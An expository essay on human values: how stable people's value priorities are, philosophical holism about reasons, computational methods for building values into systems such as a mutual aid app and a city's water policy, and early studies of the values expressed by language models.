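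People can often recognise an example of a value that they would not have thought of themselves. This supports the idea that a value stays stable while its examples change, but only up to a point. When asked about living your own life and not following the crowd, 83% of the British chose freedom, while 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which lies in an opposed part of Schwartz's circle. Translation may explain some of the difference, but the two groups don't seem to have linked this example to the same value.

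The importance people give to values varies less between countries than many people expect. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which a person's country explained only 2% to 12% of the differences in how people rated values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the average order of values in many samples with a common order for all of them, and found a correlation of at least 0.80 in 83% of the samples. However, a country's average order could stay the same for years even if each citizen's priorities changed daily, as long as the changes cancelled out.

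### Whether priorities change with the issue

Clive Seligman and Albert Katz argued in 1996 that individuals reorder their values from issue to issue. *Investigation of Dynamic Value Hierarchy in Environmental Issues* (Heath, 2004) describes their example of someone who opposes capital punishment but supports a right to abortion, and so seems to treat the sanctity of life inconsistently. Seligman and Katz suggest that this person has a separate order for each issue, ranking life above the state's freedom to kill when considering capital punishment, and a woman's free choice above life when considering abortion. To test for reordering, they measured people's values before and after having them write an essay about an issue.

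When someone seems to change the priority of a value from one issue to another, they may only think that the value applies to one issue and not the other. Maio and colleagues point out that some people see abortion, but not capital punishment, as a matter of the sanctity of life, and others see the reverse. Someone who thinks that an early embryo is not yet the kind of life this value protects can rank life first on both issues.

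Priorities can also seem to change when the only change is in how much is at stake. Suppose that Marta always gives sustainability twice the weight of comfort. In a drought, taking a short shower instead of a long one improves things by 0.6 for sustainability and makes them worse by 0.5 for comfort. Her overall score for the short shower is

2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.

When the reservoirs are full, the water she saves does less good, perhaps 0.2, and the score becomes

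2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1.

So Marta takes short showers in the drought and long ones in a wet winter. She might say that comfort matters more to her in winter, although the weights she gives her values are still two to one.

Studies that ask how important a value is in a particular setting can be hard to interpret. In *The Role of Values and Ethical Principles in Judgments of Environmental Dilemmas*, Seligman, Syme and Gilchrist (1994) asked people about values both as guiding principles in life and as guiding principles for the environment. The two sets of answers were related differently to people's views on environmental dilemmas. People may have reordered their values when they thought about the environment, or they may have considered which values were most relevant to it.

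Heath varied the situation more systematically in two surveys of residents of Victoria, Canada, with 225 and 284 participants. Participants first rated values as guiding principles in their lives, then read scenarios in which protecting the environment conflicted with economic gain. The scenarios differed in how soon the environmental damage would occur, how the decision affected the participant's own interests and what the social norm was. For each version, they rated the importance of both values again.

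Participants' ratings changed with the situation. The immediacy of the damage had the largest effect, followed by self-interest. The social norm affected ratings in the second survey, where the decision was public, but not in the first, where people decided in private. General values also guided the answers, and the more strongly someone held a value, the less the situation changed their rating of it. Ratings changed most among people who held neither value strongly.

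Imminent damage probably seems greater, so the largest effect may reflect the stakes, as with Marta's showers. The social norm is a better test of priority, because other people's opinions don't change what happens to a river. Its effect was the weakest and appeared only when others would know the decision, which suggests that some people may have changed what they said rather than what they cared about. All of the situations were also hypothetical. I think Heath's results fit a fairly stable order of values that situations shift somewhat better than they fit a separate order for every issue.

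### How steady people are over time

How researchers ask about values can affect how stable the values look. In *The Nature of Human Values* and related work, Rokeach had people rank values on several occasions. *Value System Stability in the Mass Public* (Ciuk, 2011) reports a correlation of about 0.75 between earlier and later rankings. That is high for answers about abstract words, but some rankings still changed, and part of that change will be due to careless answering.

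Ciuk proposes that a person's answer about a value depends on three things:

*u* = *t* + *c* + *e*

A person's rating of a value depends on *u* = *t* + *c* + *e*, where *t* is the value's true importance to the person, *c* is how much the context brings it to mind, and *e* is random error. Suppose that equality has a true importance of 0.75 for someone who answers "very important" whenever *u* is above 0.80. If the context adds 0.02 and there is no error, *u* is 0.77 and the person answers "somewhat important". After a news report about poverty, the context might add 0.10, which raises *u* to 0.85 and changes the answer to "very important", although *t* hasn't changed. If the person's next most important value stays at 0.60, equality ranks above it both times, so a ranking would show no change even though the rating changed.

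In a 2010 survey experiment, Ciuk found that small changes in the information people received affected their ratings of values more than their rankings. Rankings also changed somewhat, mostly because a pair of values swapped places. Ciuk also compared similar people in American surveys from 1994, 2003 and 2005. The order of values shifted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the shift did not last, as one would expect if the attacks had mainly changed which values came to mind.

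This is weaker evidence for stable priorities than it might seem. Rankings are steadier partly because they change only when one value overtakes another. The model alone also can't show that *t* is constant, since a lasting change in what comes to mind would look like a change in true importance.

Another argument for stable values comes from political science. According to *A Unified Theory of Value Based Reasoning and Public Opinion*, researchers have proposed at least 20 separate values to explain Americans' opinions on welfare, cultural issues and foreign policy, which defeats the purpose of explaining many opinions with a few general values. The paper finds that two general values can explain opinions in all three areas. If so, people don't need a new set of values for each issue, though they may still disagree about what a general value requires.

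### Whether a value always counts in the same direction

None of this research settles whether a value that counts in favour of an act in one case must do so in every other. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects a similar claim about reasons in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His view, called holism, is that a consideration that favours an action in one case may be no reason in another, or may even be a reason against it.

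If Ben borrows a book from Anna, that is normally a reason to give it back to her. If he learns that she stole it from a library, he may have no reason to return it to her. In Dancy's view, the theft disables Ben's original reason rather than providing a stronger reason that outweighs it. Reasons for belief can also change with the situation. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue.

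Dancy extends this to value. Wiping the sweat from a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that hardly seems to make the act better. If Dancy is right, designers can't safely assume that a feature adds the same amount of value in every situation. Like Pollock, Dancy allows for defaults, since he thinks some considerations are reasons unless something interferes. But he doubts that anyone could list all the exceptions in advance.

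Roger Crisp replied in 2000 that holism looks plausible only because its examples stop before they reach the ultimate reason for acting. Ben's ultimate reason for returning the book is justice, which requires him to give it to whoever has a right to it. Usually that is the person who lent it, but in this case it is the library. Justice counts in the same direction in both cases, and only the facts about who has a right to the book differ. On this view, when a value seems to change direction, only what it requires has changed.

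The reply works well for the book but less well for the torturer. A defender of constant values could deny that wiping his brow is considerate. But if people withhold the word whenever being considerate wouldn't make an act better, then "consideration always counts in favour" becomes true by definition. The defender may do better to say that the torturer's discomfort counts for a little and his victim's agony for vastly more. Some people will find that obvious and others grotesque, and it is hard to think of an argument that would persuade either group otherwise.

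Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge gave another reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept that a consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but argue that a principle can state when this happens. "Return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it" can be true in every case, even though having borrowed something isn't always a reason to return it. Holism alone therefore doesn't rule out general principles, but it does mean that a principle with no stated exceptions is likely to be wrong in some cases.

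Surveys can't test Dancy's claim, because it concerns normative reasons, but they can show that people on opposite sides of an issue cite the same values. In Kristiansen and Zanna's study of students' attitudes, both supporters and opponents of abortion on demand named equality, self-respect and inner harmony as relevant to the issue. The two sides may have been thinking of different people's equality, as Crisp's reply would suggest.

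### Goals that depend on the setting

Computer scientists who want a program to use values have to decide which parts of a value stay fixed across situations. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) keep the value general and let its goals vary with the setting. They suggest that gender equality should mean equal pay and equal chances of promotion for equal work in the workplace, and an even division of domestic tasks at home. A program acting for someone would pursue the goal that fits the setting.

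A goal of this kind can be partly satisfied, so the program uses a number to represent how fully the world satisfies it. For economic equality, the number could come from the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The program acts when satisfaction is below a set threshold. Suppose satisfaction is 1 minus the Gini index. In a society with an index of 0.4, satisfaction is 0.6, so a program with a threshold of 0.7 would try to reduce inequality, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would not.

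Montes and colleagues use the threshold to represent how much a value matters, and they let both the threshold and the order of values change with context. In their model, a value's priority and meaning therefore both depend on context, and only the general concept stays fixed. This goes further than Heath and Ciuk's evidence requires.

A threshold also combines how much someone cares about a value with how much of it is enough, though the two can vary independently. Someone might be desperate to prevent extreme inequality but quite content with moderate inequality. A low threshold would make the program stop at the right point but would also represent equality as unimportant.

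### Fairness in a mutual aid app

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, represent a value's different meanings as a graph, with an abstract label such as "fairness" at the top, more specific labels below it, and properties a computer can check at the bottom. Arrows run from general to specific and never form a loop. A specific idea can belong to several general ones, as equal treatment belongs to both equality and social justice.

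One example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to stop people from asking for help without offering it. The designers could check this by comparing how often someone asked for help with how often that person was chosen to give it. But some members might volunteer repeatedly without being chosen, and the app would then stop them from asking for help. Counting offers instead of completed tasks solves this. The choice of what to count therefore determines who can get help, even when the context and the general idea of fairness stay the same.

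Balanced give and take did not suit a second community, which supported older people, because many of its older members needed help and could not offer any. For this community, fairness meant dividing the work equally among the volunteers. The designers added this interpretation to the graph, and the single mothers then decided they wanted it too. Like the people in the matching study by Hanel and colleagues, they could recognise an interpretation of fairness they had not thought of themselves.

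Each community gives each property an importance between −1 and 1. A property with an importance of 0 drops out of that community's graph, much as a disabled reason does for Dancy. A negative importance would make the property count against the behaviour, so the model can also represent a property that switches from counting for a behaviour to counting against it. Each label's importance is the average of the importances directly below it. The older people's community gives equal workload 0.9 and the other properties 0, so fairness also gets 0.9.

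Averaging keeps the importance of a general value between that of its least and most important parts. But it also has the odd effect that caring about a second part of fairness can lower the importance the model assigns to fairness. The single mothers give balanced offers and requests 0.8 and equal workload 0.7. If these lie on separate branches, fairness gets 0.75, though it would get 0.8 from balanced offers and requests alone.

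Osman and d'Inverno score behaviour by multiplying the importance of each property by how well the behaviour satisfies it, then averaging the results. Suppose that an older member called Rosa asks for help six times and never offers any, and that two volunteers do three of the tasks each. Rosa fails completely at give and take, but the volunteers divide the work perfectly. If satisfaction runs from −1 for complete failure to 1 for complete success, the six tasks rate −1 for give and take and 1 for division of work, so their overall score can vary widely with the importance given to each property.

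| Reading of fairness | Importance of give and take | Importance of equal workload | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give and take only | 0.8 | 0 | −0.80 |
| The single mothers' later reading | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| The older people's community | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, for example, the score is (0.8 × −1 + 0.7 × 1) ÷ 2 = −0.05. It is close to 0 because a complete failure and a complete success nearly cancel out, so the score alone doesn't distinguish this community from one that is mediocre at both.

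Even a standard of equal workload needs interpreting. Suppose two volunteers have done three tasks each, and a third has signed up but nobody has called on her. Whether the division is still fair depends on whether the community counts everyone willing to help or only those who have done something.

### Who decides which reading applies

Osman and d'Inverno leave this question to each setting. A company might define the values of a robot it sells, an elected board of doctors might choose for a hospital, and the members of uHelp might vote. Osman and d'Inverno expect the people involved to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to define the properties. But defining the properties is not merely technical, because the choice between counting offers and counting completed tasks would decide whether a member who offered help but was never chosen could ask for a babysitter.

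A vote has its own problems. If only volunteers could vote, they might choose the give-and-take reading and be rid of Rosa's requests. People who need help might ignore workload altogether if they outnumbered the volunteers. As with Karl's neighbours, a reading isn't good just because people agree on it.

A reading is easier to defend if someone can explain why it suits the setting. Give and take protects people from members who could help but don't. Rosa can't help, so applying the rule to her would protect nobody and deprive her of what she needs. Both communities could accept a more general principle, that people should contribute what they can and share the burden evenly. This leads to something close to give and take among healthy single mothers, and to equal workload among volunteers who support older people. Fairness then changes less between the two communities than it appears to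 in the graph, because the same principle applies to different facts.

The explanation also gives Rosa grounds to object if the volunteers choose badly. She would have none if fairness meant whatever they had voted for. She needs a say in the decision to use those grounds, and the volunteers need one too because they know how tired they are. Someone must also decide which setting a person is in. A grandmother raising her grandson alone might belong to both communities. If she asks for help six times and offers none, the app will treat her as a freeloader in one and as a welcome member in the other.

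## Building systems on the account

The designers of uHelp built in one value, and its users could discuss what it meant. A city trying to reduce its residents' water use has to deal with several values and many people who will never meet. For projects like this, Noriega and Plaza propose a cycle of five tasks, which they call value engineering. Designers select the values, work out what they mean in this setting, represent them by something observable, choose instruments that promote them, and assess the result.

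Each task relies on at least one claim about what values do, and adds an assumption that the claims don't supply.

| Task | In a city's water policy | Claim it relies on | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Agree on labels such as "sustainability" and "fairness" | Values legitimise goals | The people affected can agree on a list |
| Contextualise | Turn each label into goals for this city | Values motivate goals and are contextual | The goals cover what matters about the value |
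| Represent | Choose measures and targets | Values rank states of the world | Observable facts show how far a value is satisfied |
| Instrument | Choose rules, information and available actions | Values motivate the people who have to act | Designers can predict how people will respond |
| Assess | Compare possible policies | Values justify actions, and may conflict | There is an agreed way to combine the scores |

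### From a label to a water bill

Selecting values produces only a list of labels. Noriega and Plaza want the owner who commissions the system, its builders and its users to agree on this list. In their example of a traffic control system, the city wants it to be safe, sustainable, inexpensive and popular. Residents want safe traffic that keeps moving, and car manufacturers want rules that are easy to follow and favour self-driving cars. "Safety" would be on most lists, though Noriega and Plaza acknowledge that it probably means different things to different users. If people can't agree on the labels and their order, the project may have to stop. They may also agree too easily because the labels are vague, and not discover that they disagree until someone chooses how to measure a value.

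Next, the group turns each label into goals. Noriega and Plaza (2022), in *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design*, use the example of a medium-sized city's water supply, where sustainability becomes the goal of reducing each person's annual use to a certain volume. But a goal for households alone doesn't cover sustainability if farms and factories take more water while households save it.

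The third task is to make each goal measurable, as either a critical state or a performance indicator. A critical state is a condition that must always hold or must never hold. For example, a home must never be without drinking water. A performance indicator is a quantity that designers track, such as domestic water use. It usually has an aspiration level, which is the lowest score that counts as satisfying the value. Noriega and Plaza's example is a 15% cut in domestic use over five years.

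Here the cycle makes its largest assumption, which Noriega and colleagues call the Objective Stance. It holds that one can measure how well a system serves a value as a function of the state of the world. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had asked for AI systems that are "provably aligned" with human values, and Noriega and colleagues take this to require objective measurement rather than a mathematical proof. They argue that designers can represent a value as a function of observable facts, because those facts fix the state of an online institution and values rank states.

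The argument has a gap, because a value may rank states by something the system doesn't record. A pensioner's meter might show very little water use for a week because she was staying with her daughter, or because she had stopped bathing for fear of the bill. The difference matters a great deal for fairness, but the meter readings are the same. The city could add a survey question, but it would first have to know that the question mattered, which it can't learn from the facts it already records.

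The assumption is safer on a platform such as Uber, where every action is a message that passes through the platform's interface. In a city, pipes can leak and people can draw water from wells or carry it in buckets without sending any message. Noriega and Plaza avoid this problem by applying the method to a simulated city, where the designers decide what the facts are.

The fourth task is to choose instruments. Noriega and colleagues distinguish three kinds: the actions people can take, the rules that govern those actions, and the information people have when they decide. To save water, a city could subsidise water-saving devices, set plumbing standards for new homes or run a campaign. Listing every action that affects a goal would produce far too many instruments, so Noriega and colleagues suggest starting with the actions that most affect the most important goals.

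In Noriega and Plaza's model, a household acts only when it has the opportunity, the capability and the motivation, and its values form part of its motivation. A subsidy therefore mainly affects capability, while a campaign mainly affects motivation. If the simulated households respond to their values more readily than real ones do, the simulation will overstate the campaign's effect. The weak links that van den Berg and colleagues found between general values and behaviour make this quite likely. The problem is more serious because Noriega and Plaza also hope that simulations will help people agree on a policy, and results that only reflect a model's assumptions can still be very persuasive.

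Finally, designers assess the policy in three ways. Effectiveness is how far it achieves the agreed goals. Adequacy compares the costs and side effects of different ways of achieving them. Acceptability is how well the policy serves each group by that group's own values, which may differ from the agreed ones. Noriega and Plaza give the example of water-saving devices in three-star hotels. Guests who care about sustainability may like them, but a multinational owner who has to pay for them probably won't, even if they save a lot of water.

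This method justifies an instrument by the states it leads to. Noriega and colleagues accept that some of their rules of thumb amount to a weak form of consequentialism. Designers identify a value with a set of goals, but only for one system and only by agreement. Critical states leave some room for rights, because a city can forbid cutting off anyone's water regardless of the other scores.

### Two policies with the same score

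Suppose a city adopts Noriega and Plaza's target of a 15% cut in domestic water use and decides that no more than 5% of households should face bills they can't afford. It gives sustainability a weight of 0.6 and fairness 0.4, and has to choose between subsidies for water-saving devices and a steep tariff. All the numbers except the 15% target are imaginary.

The city scores the two values like this, with a maximum of 1 for each:

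sustainability = cut in use ÷ 15%

fairness = 5% ÷ share of households with unaffordable bills

| | Subsidies | Steep tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in water use | 10% | 15% |
| Households with unaffordable bills | 4% | 10% |
| Score for sustainability | 0.67 | 1 |
| Score for fairness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score of the worst-served value | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Total weight of the values whose targets it meets | 0.4 | 0.6 |

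The weighted average for subsidies is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and for the tariff it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the policies tie. If the city judges each policy by the value it serves worst, it should choose the subsidies. If it counts only the targets that a policy meets, it should choose the tariff.

The account doesn't determine which rule to use, and Noriega and colleagues deliberately leave the choice to the people designing each system. Averaging makes sense if doing well on one value can make up for doing badly on another. Counting targets makes sense if a target marks a real threshold, such as the level of use above which the reservoir would run dry. These reasons for choosing a rule come from facts about reservoirs and moral views about who owes what to whom, not from the weights.

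The result also depends on whether the city measures the households that can't afford their bills or the households that can. If it measured those that can, the target would be 95% and the tariff would reach 90%, although the households' circumstances would be the same. The tariff's fairness score would be 90 ÷ 95, or 0.95, and its weighted average would rise to 0.98. The subsidies would still score 0.8, and the tariff would now win under all three rules.

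Measuring acceptability reveals disagreements that the tie conceals. A poor household might give fairness a weight of 0.8 and sustainability 0.2, so the subsidies would score 0.93 and the tariff 0.6. An environmental group with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the subsidies 0.7 and the tariff 0.95. Averaging these scores would hide the disagreement again. The city might do better to look for a third policy, such as a gentler tariff that pays for the subsidies. Noriega and Plaza's example combines a tariff, subsidies and a campaign. A scoring rule can rank such a package only after someone has thought of it.

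### Reaching the target and missing the value

A city can reach its target without serving the value behind it. Under the steep tariff, the poorest families might wash less to keep their bills down. That would reduce water use and keep their bills affordable, so the policy would score well on both sustainability and fairness even though the poorest were going without.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) made a similar substitution in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, where they applied their method to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. They used consent as a proxy for the value of autonomy, and from it derived the goal of monitoring only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Software then translated the goals into rules of the form "when this happens, do that, unless something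 else is true" and checked whether the rules could conflict.

It found that two rules conflicted if a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the sensors were tracking them outdoors. One rule required the tracking to stop and the other required it to continue, which left the controller stuck. Two experts in software requirements negotiated a solution with the engineer responsible for the system, who objected that stopping the sensors would undermine its main function. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

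The method exposed the conflict before anyone wore the sensors, but the solution is less satisfactory. Anonymous data protects the patient's privacy but not their autonomy, because the sensors would go on tracking someone who had withdrawn consent. A patient might have noticed this problem, but none took part in the negotiation. Silva Junior and colleagues present the study as a preliminary evaluation, so it shows that the method can find a conflict, but not that it leads to good settlements.

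### Programs that search for rules

A city could design a tariff in thousands of ways, too many to compare by hand. Montes and colleagues have automated the search for good norms. They consider a norm aligned with a value if the outcomes it encourages satisfy the goals that capture what the value means in that context. A program can therefore generate many sets of norms, predict the outcomes of each and keep the best aligned.

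Predicting the outcomes is the hard part. Nieves Montes's doctoral thesis, which Sierra and Osman supervised, includes a language for writing down the rules of a situation and a program that turns them into a game. Standard game theory then gives the probability of each outcome, and the program scores the outcomes by the value in question.

For example, suppose a hosepipe ban with a small fine gives a 50% chance of full reservoirs, and one with a large fine gives an 80% chance. If full reservoirs score 1 for sustainability and low ones score 0, the expected scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the large fine is better aligned with sustainability. But those probabilities depend on how the players in the game behave. If the large fine made people so resentful that they watered their gardens at night, the small fine could score higher.

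In the final part of the thesis, an agent can estimate at runtime what another agent values and judge the norms from that point of view. This could help two agents negotiate rules that both have to live with. It doesn't remove the problem of proxies, and a thorough search may make that problem worse. A program that tries every tariff will find one that meets the fairness target by making poor families wash less, which a committee might never have thought of, and nothing in the target rules it out.

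### Learning what people value from their choices

The search also needs weights, and few people can say whether sustainability matters one and a half times as much to them as fairness. Some researchers try to infer the weights from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Andrés Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues analysed the choices of 388 Swiss rail travellers. Each had chosen nine times between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

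The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of comparisons where each route had one of these advantages, they let the program determine which was more comfortable.

With a single set of weights for everyone, the program reproduced 80.7% of the choices and gave nearly all the weight to comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had defined comfort loosely, which let the program count as comfort whatever time and cost didn't explain. The result doesn't show that the Swiss care about little besides comfort.

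Sorting the travellers into three groups raised the figure to 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, still gave most weight to comfort. About 88 people favoured time, with some concern for comfort, and about 38 favoured low cost. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and shoppers 16% of the low-cost group but 8% of the sample.

The program had no information about the purpose of the trips when it formed the groups, so this is some evidence that the groups reflect a real difference between travellers. That difference may not be one of values, though, since a manager might take a fast train when an employer pays and look for a cheap one on a personal trip. Each traveller in the data made only one kind of trip, so the study can't separate what people value from the situation they were in.

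Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted a model to the preferences without using values, and it reproduced 96.4% of the choices. They regard their own model's lower accuracy as a trade-off for making it understandable to people. A defender of revealed preference might reply that using values made the predictions worse. The comparison is a little unfair to values, since their values-based model included only three and combined them in the simplest possible way. But it shows that a list of weights can omit much of what motivates people.

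To check whether a program has learned the right weights, researchers need to know the true weights in advance. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore used simulated people. Simulated firefighters balanced professionalism (following good practice) against "proximity" (saving lives at almost any risk). Simulated drivers crossing part of Shanghai's road network balanced sustainability, comfort and efficiency, measured respectively by fuel, speed and travel time. The learned weights predicted over 99% of the firefighters' preferences and at least 95% of the drivers'.

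Some of the drivers' weights were wrong all the same.

| Value | A simulated driver's real weight | Weight the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.15 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.45 |

This driver did not care about fuel. But the faster roads in the simulation also tended to save fuel, so a driver who only wanted to arrive quickly chose the same routes as one who also cared a little about the environment. Watching the driver for longer on these roads could not have shown which of the two it was.

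The mistake is harmless until the roads change. Suppose a new tunnel saves one unit of time and is just as comfortable as the old route, but uses four more units of fuel. The tunnel is better by 0.67 under the driver's real weights, but worse by 0.15 under the learned weights (0.45 − 4 × 0.15 = −0.15). A navigation program using the learned weights would wrongly recommend the old route, even if it had predicted the driver's choices almost perfectly for years.

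### A household agent that sets its own goals

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a simulated home that decides for itself what to do, whereas a navigation program needs someone to give it a destination. The agent is a fairly literal attempt to implement the claim that values motivate goals.

Zhang and colleagues started from Schwartz's ten values and reduced them to seven drives. They divided security into bodily needs, such as food and sleep, and an orderly home. They merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", replaced self-direction with "enrichment", and kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement. They left out power, tradition and universalism because they thought these had no natural place in the daily life of one agent at home. But universalism includes concern for nature, which Marta's household would probably say does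 belong at home. Without it, the agent has no drive to turn off a running tap for the sake of the river.

Designers give the agent a persona, which is a set of weights for the seven drives. A language model proposes goals that would serve the persona, such as a clean kitchen, and then criticises and revises the list over several rounds. A conventional planning program works out the steps for each goal and rejects any goal the agent can't reach from the current state of the home. After each success, the language model reconsiders the remaining goals.

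In ten scenarios, the agent gained an average of 17.1 units of value, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other methods. It also performed about 16 kinds of action, while no other method averaged more than 11. A language model awarded the units, though its scores correlated strongly with human judgements in a small check with 13 people.

If values motivate goals as Schwartz describes, an agent's behaviour should show which values matter most to it. The new agent was no better at acting in character in this sense than the best of the other methods. A language model tried to infer each persona's priorities from the agent's behaviour alone, and its guesses matched the real priorities with a score of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The best other method scored 0.81, even though it gained the least value. The new agent did more of what its drives favoured, without making it any clearer which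 drives mattered most.

The simulated home comes with a complete list of facts, such as which apple is on which table, and of what the agent can do with each object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't add to the list, for example by discovering that a bowl can also serve as a lid. Real kitchens have no such list. Noriega and colleagues face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they have yet to explore whether their method works for AI systems other than online institutions. Even if the method works for other systems, the measures may not, since a good test of whether water bills are fair doesn't help decide who should get a hospital bed.

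### When rules and values drift apart

Measures can also go out of date within a single system, as members come and go and change their minds. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, set out a research programme on this problem. They say a system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values align. Their examples of misalignment include passengers who ignore a strict mask rule, people who have to accept a vaccination they object to, and a vaccination rule that outlasts the pandemic. The organisation can respond by revising its norms, and its members by reflecting on their values.

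Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda, and some of the measurements it calls for don't exist yet. For instance, nobody has a good way to distinguish people who follow a rule out of conviction from people who only fear the penalty. If a whole city obeys a hosepipe ban, compliance is 100% either way, and the difference would appear only if inspections stopped. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest looking at other signs, such as patterns of rule-breaking, open challenges to a rule and how people feel about its enforcement. They also want to find the tipping points at which a change in values forces a change in the rules, or a successful rule changes what people value.

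A system can be in equilibrium and still be bad. If Karl's town passed a law that kept mixed-race couples out of its flats, the law would fit most residents' values very well. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise that some disobedience may be desirable, and they want measures of alignment to take account of minorities. An organisation could also reach equilibrium by persuading its members to want whatever its rules already require. Ajmeri and colleagues want people to keep their autonomy when they reflect on their values, but their definition of equilibrium does not include this requirement.

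### Two other foundations

Karl's town is a problem for any method that starts from the values people happen to hold. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) starts instead from material value ethics, a philosophical tradition in which values exist independently of anyone's preferences, much like the principles of geometry. On this view, privacy keeps its value even if the head of a company thinks it is outdated. The tradition also holds that people become aware of values by feeling attracted to what is good or repelled by what is bad.

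Spiekermann and Winkler developed their method alongside a standard for ethical design from the engineering association IEEE. They want each company to discover which values matter for its product, so they don't provide a list. In one case study, a start-up was planning a service that let patients consult doctors by video. It identified 20 groups with a stake in the service, including older people without internet access and young doctors who didn't yet have good ratings. Spiekermann and Winkler also hold companies responsible for their partners. If hackers stole medical records from the start-up's cloud provider, patients would stop trusting the start-up, even if its own software was secure.

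With this foundation, designers can say that everyone involved has agreed on the wrong values, which Noriega and colleagues can't easily say. It is less helpful for finding out when that has happened. Karl feels strongly repelled by the thought of a mixed-race couple in his flat, and he could claim that this feeling reveals a value his sister can't perceive. To answer him, designers would need evidence and argument, as well as feeling, to show that his beliefs about race are false.

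Spiekermann and Winkler also describe values in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They use Kluckhohn's definition, which describes something a person holds, but then say that values exist whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right that feeling gives better access to values than any objective measure does, a fairness score of 0.5 would be at most a clue to whether a water tariff is fair.

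Joe Edelman, who writes about the design of social systems, thinks words such as "fairness" and "honesty" are too vague to be values. He defines a value as a guide to what to pay attention to in a certain kind of situation. Someone who values honesty with friends might look out for things they are tempted to leave unsaid. They count this as part of living well, and would do it even if it didn't make their friends like them more. Two people who both say they value honesty may pay attention to quite different things, and could learn from each other. No short list could cover these values, because small groups of people have discovered a vast number of them.

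This approach would change the first task in the cycle most. The city would ask residents what they look for when they judge whether a water bill is fair, rather than how much they value fairness. One might look for people who are going without water, and another might check whether the owners of swimming pools pay more. The city would then learn how residents disagree about fairness before anyone chose a measure, and it would be more likely to hear about the pensioner who has stopped bathing. But paying attention to the right things doesn't settle how to trade them off. Two officials could both notice the pensioner and still disagree about whether to accept unaffordable bills for 10% of households to cut the city's water use by 15% instead of 10%.

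## Whether language models have values in this sense

The pensioner who stopped bathing might ask a chatbot whether to complain to the city or borrow money from her daughter. Its advice will favour some considerations, such as independence or family ties, over others. Researchers often describe such patterns as the values of the underlying language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and then trained further to act as an assistant. The household agent's designers set the weights of its drives, but a general-purpose model has no such preset drive weights against which to check a description of its values.

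The word "values" can refer to at least three things in a language model. The model can say that privacy matters when asked. Its answers can consistently take privacy into account, even if they never use the word. And privacy can affect what the model does as an agent, such as when it sends emails or edits files on its own. These three often don't match in people, and they may not match in a model either.

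### Asking a model what it values

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire to ask five models how far AI assistants should align with each of 56 value items from Schwartz. The questionnaire described an assistant helping someone in one of seven countries, for example with a decision about health care. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with human answers, the best model scored only 0.529. For instance, people often endorsed national security, while the models largely rejected it.

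The question is about how AI assistants should behave, though, and someone can care deeply about national security without wanting a medical chatbot to promote it. The human sample is also small. Only 112 people answered for 28 combinations of country and situation, an average of four per combination.

Shen and colleagues put each question to the models in eight wordings and averaged the answers, because wording strongly affects them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, review studies in which models' questionnaire results changed with the language of the prompt, the response format and the order of the questions or options. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a claim by Pfeffer and colleagues that OpenAI's o1-mini is much more utilitarian than its GPT-4o in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Pfeffer and colleagues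 had not varied their prompt, and the replication cites research in which formatting changes alone moved models' outputs by up to 76 percentage points.

Ciuk found that people's ratings of values also shift with context, so unstable answers don't prove that a model has no values. But if a study compares two models using only one wording, any difference it finds may be due more to the wording than to the models.

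### Values in ordinary answers

Researchers can study what models write when people use them instead of giving them questionnaires. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) took 700,000 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended on more than facts, and had another copy of Claude label the values in each one. If a user complained that their job didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

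This produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of the conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Three quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

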